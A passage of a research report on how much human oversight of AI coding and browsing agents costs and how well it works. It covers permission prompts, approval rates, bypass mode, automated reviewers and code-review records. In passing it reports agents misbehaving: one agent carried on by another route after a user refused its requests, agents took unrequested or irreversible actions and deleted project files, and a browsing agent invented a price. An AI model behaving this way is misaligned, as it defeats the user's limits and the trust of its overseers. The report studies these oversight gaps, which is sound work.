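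One group approved or refused every action. For another, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participants. The last group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Total time, including setting rules | Unrequested actions blocked |
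|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 60% |
| AI model allows some and refers the rest | 10.0 | 120 s | 54% |
| Participant's own standing rules | 10.9 | 129 s | 40% |

The AI model removed 44% of the prompts but reduced the time participants spent reviewing them by only 16%. Participants spent about 8 seconds per prompt when they saw every prompt and 12 when the model had removed eight of them, probably because it had removed the easy ones. A company that estimates its savings by counting the prompts removed would therefore overestimate them. People who saw fewer prompts didn't block more of the unrequested actions, so having fewer decisions did not visibly improve their attention.

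Standing rules gave the least protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, which postponed the decision until the action came up. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. The reason is unclear, but setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. These results call for some caution because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the rules group, and the difference in blocking between the rules and the AI model wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Setting rules may also have saved no time, though any saving would probably grow with longer use, since people set the rules once and an 18-action day gives them little chance to benefit.

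Neither experiment interrupted anyone's real work. The volunteers only had to answer, so the 16 or 33 seconds in Hossain and colleagues' results don't include time lost to interruption.

People caught far more in these experiments than in Anthropic's. Volunteers with the short description stopped 45% of harmful requests, and Yan's participants blocked 60% of unrequested actions when they saw every one. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game whose players caught about two-thirds of the threats over some 40,000 plays. The game wasn't a controlled study, and its players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about a third of the commands. Many caught threats by refusing almost everything. About 35% of players stopped every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

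These experiments differ in many ways, including how obvious the harm was. Still, in every experiment where people caught many bad requests, at least a third of the requests were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad request per session and weren't expecting it. A working engineer might go weeks without seeing a dangerous command, so Anthropic's experiment is probably the better guide to how often people look closely.

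### Checking an agent's finished work

Approving one action takes seconds, but checking a finished task can take minutes because the reviewer has to work out what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

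In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and talked through what they were doing. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, ten ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, made in six attempts, was estimating the price for a child when the agent couldn't find it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the agent's record long and repetitive, and several doubted what it had done but decided not to check.

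The second study compared three ways to summarise the record. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants caught 39% of wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they caught 65%, but took about nine minutes per task instead of six and a half. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the process clearly but hides mistakes within a step.

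For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four finished answers with the agent's ordinary display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Outcome | Ordinary display | New display | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
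| Time, when the participant found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), when the participant missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary. In the first row, the new display saved 41 seconds, and times within each group varied by about 62 seconds (the standard deviation), so the effect size is about two-thirds. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The sign shows only the direction of the difference, so a negative number in the time rows means faster.

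The 95% interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For time spent finding errors, it includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. That row also excludes cases in which the participant missed the error. Over all answers, the new display saved 12 seconds, or 5%. The four-point improvement in accuracy is the difference between 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display and 35 out of 48 with the other.

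Twelve people are enough to reveal a serious problem, such as several experienced users failing to notice that an agent has invented a price. But the sample is too small to measure a modest improvement. When each person tries both displays, a standard statistical test has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its standardized size is about 0.9 or larger. This study would therefore look much the same whether the new display saved a useful amount of time or none.

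The most worrying result is that people who missed an error were more confident with the new display, possibly because it showed them a row of green ticks. The interval for this increase also nearly reaches zero, however. Companies often judge a review tool by reviewers' speed and confidence, so this display would look like a success even if reviewers let through almost as many errors as before.

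The study also leaves out several costs. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, which cut short the longest reviews, and they didn't have to fix anything. The researchers wrote the display's annotations by hand, and a company would need software or people to produce them.

### Developers with and without AI

An experiment can also measure the time a whole job takes, including checking. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an early 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, it decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster,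 and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The researchers also labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for it. A job that took 100 minutes by hand would take 119 with AI. If those shares held for every task, about 11 of the 119 minutes would go to reviewing and cleaning up, and five to waiting. Those 16 minutes are close to the 19-minute slowdown, but they don't fully explain it, because developers using AI also spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time idle or writing instructions for the AI.

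The 9% combines oversight (reading the AI's code) with rework (cleaning it up). Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

The figure also leaves out the time that other developers spent reviewing the code. Developers submitted their work as a pull request, a proposed code change that another developer usually reviews before it becomes part of the project. Becker and colleagues did count the time that the submitting developer spent responding to the review. If AI-assisted code takes longer to review, this design would miss the reviewer's extra time.

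The trial is now mostly of historical interest because the developers in it mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the models of late 2026. The share of time spent on checking could have risen or fallen since then, because better models produce work that needs less correction but also shorten the rest of the job.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In the results METR (2026) published in February, tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer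 finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent was running. Oversight is hard to time for the same reason. An engineer who checks on three agents in turn while writing a report cannot easily say how many minutes went to each task, and the time lost in switching does not belong to any of them.

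More recent estimates are higher but rest on weaker methods. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR warns that respondents may have overestimated, as the developers it studied in 2025 did. It also asked how respondents review AI output but did not analyse the answers. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output there. Others at METR disagree. Both estimates are of total output, so they can't be used to work out how much time people spent checking the AI's work.

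### When someone can see how much you use AI

Oversight can also apply to the person who uses the AI. A company might record how often an employee accepts an AI's suggestions, to check that the employee is still using their own judgment. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tested how this kind of monitoring affects people's work. Almog hired 450 freelancers on the job platform Upwork, and each sorted 50 blurred pictures into categories such as dogs, boats and clocks. They chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then switch to it. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time, which was better than any of them managed alone.

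A personnel specialist then scored the workers, and higher scores gave them a better chance of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for a randomly chosen group, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had been told to look for whoever would be most accurate at the same task.

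When the specialist could see how much workers relied on AI, the workers switched to its answer for 26.2% of the pictures instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They also spent about two seconds longer on each first choice, though the evidence for this is weaker, and they didn't get more of those choices right. Over 50 pictures, this comes to more than one additional wrong answer and nearly two more minutes of work.

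Workers who expected someone to see how much they relied on the AI did not get better at spotting its mistakes. Almog simulated randomly rejecting 14% of the recommendations that workers in the private group had accepted. In the simulation, their gain from using AI fell to almost exactly that of the workers whose reliance was visible. A manager who tries to prevent rubber-stamping by treating a low override rate as a sign of careless review may therefore get more overrides, including of correct answers, without any more careful checking.

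The fear of being judged is hard to remove. Almog told some workers that the specialist already knew about their good record on the platform, but this made no difference. The workers also had reason to worry. When Almog asked returning workers to score other people's results, and paid them to pick those who would be most accurate, they deducted slightly more points for three extra uses of the AI's answer than for one mistake. Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found that people relied less on AI and performed worse when observed, even when being observed could not affect their pay or reputation.

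The loss of accuracy depends on the AI being better than the worker. If it had been right only half the time, people who relied on it less might have done better. The workers in Almog's experiment also saw the AI's recommendation every time, so they could reject it but not avoid it. In an office, an employee who dislikes being watched can avoid the approved tool altogether, or use another one where the employer can't see it. This may be the largest productivity loss in an office, and the experiment didn't measure it.

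In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested how people work when they expect an AI to judge the results. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures each, with bonuses for the best. They told about half of them that a graduate student would judge the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. The people told that ChatGPT would judge them wrote longer captions (251 characters on average instead of 229) in less time (85 seconds instead of 94), but both human and AI graders rated their captions lower than the other group's captions of the same length. The ChatGPT group was also almost twice as likely to use outside tools, which Almog and colleagues detected mainly from pasted text.

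This result shows that replacing a human checker with an automated one can change the work itself. It isn't evidence that AI monitoring drives people to shadow AI, because nobody had forbidden those tools. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT, plus a day to write the program, and $6,480 with three graduate students, who spent an average of 54 hours each. A company that compared only those costs would miss the drop in quality.

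## Usage records of permission prompts in coding agents

The people in those experiments answered prompts about work that wasn't theirs. Companies that make coding agents also have telemetry (automatically recorded usage data) on how developers answer prompts in their own projects. It covers far more people, and their answers have real consequences. But nobody planted dangerous commands in these projects, so the approval rates in these records don't show how often users should have refused.

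### What a prompt costs

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user can approve the action, approve it and choose "don't ask again" for similar ones, or refuse. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks less often because it works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can act freely, and needs permission only to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone.

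A single request to an agent can lead to many permission prompts. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. The agents took an average of 10.8 actions per request, such as running a command. Half the requests needed two actions or fewer, but a tenth needed 30 or more. Many actions, such as reading a file, need no permission, but a developer who approves the rest one at a time may have to return to the same request repeatedly. One developer complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of being faster.

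A coding agent waits until someone answers its permission prompt. SyFI's *TraceLab*, the website that accompanies the data, compares how long Codex's actions took from start to finish with how long the commands themselves ran. The difference was 129.7 hours out of 598.6, or 21.7%. This is an upper limit on the time these sessions lost to approvals, because it also includes technical delays such as starting a command. The typical gap was 0.16 seconds, and 90% of gaps were 0.31 seconds or less, so at least three-quarters of the waiting came from the tenth of actions with the longest gaps. Some of those gaps may come from prompts that appeared while the developer was looking at something else.

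The published data don't show which actions needed approval or how many developers had switched prompts off. Someone who approved every action by hand could have lost much more time. The loss can also be far greater when nobody is there to answer a prompt. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about the company's customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. An unanswered prompt at 10:05 p.m. could have left the agent idle all night.

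### Approval rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 97%. It acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argued that the high rate suggests many users approve prompts without reviewing each one.

The rate alone doesn't support that inference. When OpenAI had a separate AI agent review the 720 actions outside the sandbox, it approved 713 of them, or 99%. In a test with artificial cases, that agent missed about 10% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Even so, a person who read all 720 requests carefully would probably have approved nearly all of them.

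Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless ones because they want the agent to do something else. A careless reviewer also refuses 30 prompts, but almost none of the dangerous ones.

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused (of 10) | Harmless prompts refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Careless | 1 | 29 | 97% |

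A company can't tell careful approvals from rubber-stamping unless it knows which prompts were dangerous. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers stopped 13.6% of planted commands, is therefore much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97% approval rate. The increase from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agents may have proposed fewer bad actions. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted prompts the same way both times.

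Anthropic contrasts the 3% of prompts that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject. In plan mode, Claude Code studies the project and writes a proposal before editing any code. The contrast shows that users don't say yes to every dialog box, but it doesn't show that they neglect permission prompts, because the same level of care could produce both figures. A plan contains many decisions, while a prompt usually contains one. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each decision, independently of the others, a plan with 16 decisions would have a 39% chance of drawing at least one objection.

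Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command. The option for rejecting a plan in Claude Code is "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for a revision. People who use plan mode may also be those who most want to review the agent's approach. Still, the contrast suggests that developers will put effort into a review when they can understand the proposal and improve it. A permission prompt often shows a technical command, which leaves them little to discuss.

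Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining greater privileges.

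Respondents probably overstate how well they save their attention for risky requests, since few people like to admit that they approve things unread, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands. A high approval rate would be no cause for concern if people did focus on the risky requests.

One interviewee said that with a three-hour deadline, they would test whether the code worked and ship it without reading any of it. Another refused several of Codex's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on with a new approach. The developer couldn't tell whether this approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Refusing a command may therefore not prevent the agent from doing what the user objected to in another way.

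### Allow rules and bypass mode

The approval rate covers only the prompts users still see, and many users have turned off a large share of their prompts. An allow rule lets Claude Code run certain commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule by hand as of June 2026, and that figure was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

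Some rules are narrow and sensible, such as one that lets the agent run a program that formats code. Others remove nearly all the protection. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes or uploads files. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command outright and another 43% have rules of the "python" kind, but its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of the protection; if they are shares of those with a rule, about half did. Trębacz and colleagues also found a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI who allowed every command beginning with "python", so the habit isn't limited to one product.

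Claude Code also has a bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. The 62% includes both people who once told the agent not to ask again before listing files and people who use bypass mode every day. The share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is more informative.

Developers who bypass permission prompts aren't necessarily reckless. They can run an agent in an isolated copy of a project, where the worst outcome is having to make a new copy, and several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they relax when the agent is in a sandbox. Anthropic doesn't report how many bypass sessions ran in isolation. In those that didn't, the developer's employer saved the time spent on prompts by giving up the control. A company that counts only the prompts its developers answer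 would record these sessions as oversight that took little time.

These figures reflect an earlier default. Anthropic has since made auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, though sessions still start in manual mode under some settings and in some organisations. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, which would otherwise let commands skip its automated check.

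### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

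Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring approval of every action would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

The figures fit that account, but interruptions might rise for other reasons. Users who have switched prompts off can no longer refuse an action at the prompt and have to interrupt instead, so some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users start with prompts because that is the product's default. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about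 five a day. Such unusually heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

Most interruptions seem to serve the quality and speed of the work. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Less often, they interrupted because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing harm was not among the common reasons, though some corrections may have prevented it.

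*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside the company, using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its code had failed. The rates were similar when the agent had written more than 99% of the final code. These developers were clearly still paying attention to results.

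But users who check results can miss problems that don't stop a program from working. Baumann and colleagues used an automated scanner to count new security flaws in the same data. Code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of weaker supervision. The scan does show that finished code can have serious faults even when users often complain to the agent.

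Interrupting also works only if the user notices in time and can undo the action. In a separate sample of agents' actions from customers' own systems, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents take many actions per request, so if that rate held in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, an agent would do something irreversible about once every 12 requests. A developer watching three or four sessions at once is unlikely to catch such an action before it happens.

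The agent can also stop to ask a question, and Anthropic found that Claude Code did so more often than users interrupted it. In Baumann and colleagues' sample, users interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification, which it did in only about 3% of turns. Auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking, so users can't count on it to ask when they need to step in.

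Many experienced users have moved their attention from individual commands to the finished work, which takes less time and is often where they can contribute most, so it would be unfair to call all of this neglect. Some also check more carefully when the stakes are higher. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. However, Anthropic chose which customers to feature, and usage records don't show how common this practice is. Checking results afterward also can't replace checking beforehand when a harmful action takes effect immediately.

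### Reports of damaged files

Public reports give some idea of what happens when these checks fail. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 identified a weakness not yet shown to cause harm.

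Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the reports (36%). In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. A few reports involved both. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. Reading the prompt for longer wouldn't help unless the user also opened the file.

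Failures by the AI model were a factor in 168 reports, and failures by the software around it were a factor in 218. Failures of user review were therefore the least common of the three causes, although the categories overlap. They can also result from the other two. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

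The reports can't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of 290 reports (28%), close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. These similar percentages don't establish that prompts make little difference, because the reports cover 13 products and some describe weaknesses that nobody encountered in real work. Users who lost files may also not mention that they had switched off the prompts, and people rarely post about accidents that a prompt prevented.

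When prompts fail, the damage can be large. Among the reports of harm or attacks that stated whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets users undo an agent's changes, so they have an interest in showing that prompts fall short, but their examples are public, so readers can check them.

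Anthropic has also compared harm with and without prompts, using an AI model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This suggests that users approved some seriously harmful actions. The percentages don't give the risk per session, which also depends on how often each kind of session was flagged. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have the higher overall rate of harm.

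### The claim of 25% more pull requests

Anthropic also says that users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode "ship about 25% more" pull requests. If removing prompts caused the whole difference, then answering prompts, getting back into other work and waiting for idle agents would previously have taken up a fifth of the time spent on each pull request. That is possible for someone who runs several agents at once.

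The comparison can't show that auto mode caused the increase in pull requests, because these users chose to turn it on. Developers who already rely heavily on agents see the most prompts and have the most reason to switch, and they would probably ship more pull requests anyway. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared auto mode users with colleagues who hadn't switched or with their own earlier output. If it used their earlier output, better models and growing experience could account for some of the increase.

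Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. The change removed many interruptions, as intended, but this figure doesn't measure how much work developers finished. Developers who answered prompts while they were already waiting for the agent may have gained little.

Anthropic could produce a better estimate from its own records. It planned to make auto mode the default for new sessions on Team plans on 14 August 2026, while leaving it optional for Enterprise customers at first. Comparing how output changed in the two groups while their defaults differed would reduce self-selection bias, because many Team users got auto mode without asking for it. The comparison should include everyone who received the new default, even those who switched back.

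More pull requests also mean more work for reviewers. In the earlier queueing example, a 25% increase would take the reviewer from eight requests a day to ten, at which point the queue would grow without limit.

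## Company records of code review

The queue would grow without limit only if the company kept reviewing every change in the same way. It could instead find more reviewers, review less carefully, or have software do part of the work. Sites such as GitHub record who opened each pull request, who approved it, what they wrote and when it merged. A company's records can therefore show which of these responses occurred, but not how long anyone spent reading.

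### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit the use of its AI coding tools. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

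Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Over the same period, the share of pull requests the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they first used an AI tool. They then adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while those coworkers went from 20 to 24. The developer's output grew 1.5 times and the coworkers' 1.2 times, so the estimated effect of AI would be a 25% increase (1.5 divided by 1.2). The method works even if the people who adopted AI were more productive to begin with, but it assumes that both groups' output would have changed by the same proportion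 without AI.

By this method, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its old level by April 2026 as developers used the tools more. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the estimated increase ranges from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. He et al. conclude that AI raised the company's output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its old level. They give a range because they can't tell whether AI also caused the increase that all developers shared.

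The comparison can't isolate AI's effect on code review. Everyone got automated reviewers at about the same time, so there was no control group. The review figures describe one company over time, and other changes there could have contributed to them.

### How review changed

By 2026 the company had more developers, and they were more productive, so the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

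The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, in which a person approves a change without writing anything, stayed at roughly half of all pull requests.

These percentages are shares of a fast-growing total, so they don't show how the amount of reviewing changed. The table converts them into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

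| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| No recorded human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on two-thirds more pull requests, an increase slightly larger than the growth in reviewers but smaller than the growth in code volume. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. People approved nearly all the additional code without comment or didn't review it at all, and the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

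The doubled load also overstates the increase in each reviewer's work, because it counts pull requests that no person reviewed. Human-reviewed pull requests rose from 89 to 211 in the table. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewed about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before, assuming that the number of reviewers per pull request stayed the same.

Much of this extra work isn't due to AI oversight, because the company would also have needed about twice as much review if its engineers had written twice as much code by hand.

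### What a silent approval shows

Silent approvals, like approvals of permission prompts, can be careful or careless, so counting them doesn't measure rubber-stamping. Half of the company's pull requests already got a silent approval in early 2025, when AI wrote very few of them.

The median reviewer's approvals without comments roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed flat. If reviewers had read every change as carefully as before, and the changes had contained as many problems, reviews with comments should have risen too.

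There may be an innocent explanation. The code may have improved, or automated reviewers may have pointed out the problems that people used to mention, leaving them little to add. The second explanation fits a company where 84% of changes get an automated review, but it is also consistent with rubber-stamping. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports hearing that some developers approve a change if the AI reviewer has no real comments. In that case the automated review is the only real check, and waiting for human approval delays the change without making it safer.

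He and colleagues don't report how many faults the automated reviewers caught or missed, so the records can't show whether the company lost protection by relying on those reviewers. The company could find out with fairly little work by having a second engineer carefully reread a random sample of silently approved changes and count the serious faults. Repeating this with a sample from 2024 would show whether silent approvals had become less reliable.

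### How much longer AI-written changes took

After the target was set, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to be merged or closed after their first human review than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They also waited about 15% longer for that first review and drew about 9% more human comments. They went through no more rounds of revision, and people were just as likely to review them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), however, cites a finding from 278,790 review conversations that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

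The 20% probably understates how much AI slowed reviews at this company. AI-labelled changes and other changes wait for the same reviewers, so if the volume of AI-written code delayed every review by a day, the delay would not appear in the comparison. The adjustment for size may also hide some of the slowdown. The median AI-labelled change had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. If AI uses more lines to do the same job, it adds to reviewers' reading time, but the adjustment removes that effect. However, developers may have given AI the more complicated work, which would make the 20% too high.

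The shared queue affected delays across the company. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth originally took about 63 hours or more from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the threshold peaked at about 66 hours, then fell because fewer pull requests received a written human comment.

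### What the revert rate misses

The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if weaker review had let many more bad changes through. He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair AI-written code. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store of a project's code). But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these developers seem to have been busier overall.

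This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence against slower or less visible harm. Engineers revert a change only after noticing a fault, and even then they often write a new fix instead. The model estimates that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The records don't show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

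The revert rate also misses security flaws that nobody has found, outages that engineers ended without a revert, and code that works but will be hard to change. If a faulty change exposes customer data, the revert doesn't record the harm. The rate can also fall because a company makes more routine changes, even if no individual change is safer. It can overstate defects too, because, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out, a revert can follow from a redesign or other maintenance.

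A more direct measure is whether a change introduced a bug. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged changes by coding agents with 2,275 by people in public Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. But someone had decided to merge all of these changes, so the result doesn't show how many bugs there would have been without review.

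### Telemetry from two vendors

Faros AI and LinearB, which sell software for measuring engineering teams, have published figures from many more companies. Both have a commercial interest in showing that AI causes problems their customers need to measure.

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of telemetry from 22,000 developers. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

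| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Median wait for the first review | +157% |
| Average time in review | +200% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Pull requests merged with no review by a person or an AI | +31% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |

The 31% is a relative increase, not the share of pull requests merged without review. If 10% of pull requests had previously merged without review, a 31% rise would bring that to about 13%. If Faros counted unreviewed merges rather than their share of all merges, part of the rise would come from developers merging 16% more pull requests.

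The incident figures are inconsistent. If incidents per pull request had more than tripled while developers merged more, monthly incidents should have risen about fourfold unless the teams shrank substantially, but they rose by 58%. Faros may have calculated the two figures from different groups of teams, since not every customer records everything. Either way, the claim that each merged change became three times as likely to cause an incident needs better evidence.

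Faros also published only measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use, so readers don't see what stayed the same. Its analysis had no control group, so reorganisations, staff cuts or other changes that happened as AI use grew could account for part of the difference. The increase in review times is large enough that AI probably contributed, but the percentages are poor estimates of AI's effect.

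LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. It compares kinds of pull requests, whereas Faros compared teams at different times. The table gives 75th percentiles, so three-quarters of pull requests were at or below each figure.

| Who wrote the change | Lines changed | Wait until review starts | Review start to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
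| An AI agent, which also opened the pull request | 293 | 17.6 h | 6.4 h |
| A developer with AI help | 408 | 8.3 h | 3.2 h |
| A developer without AI | 157 | 3.4 h | 4.2 h |

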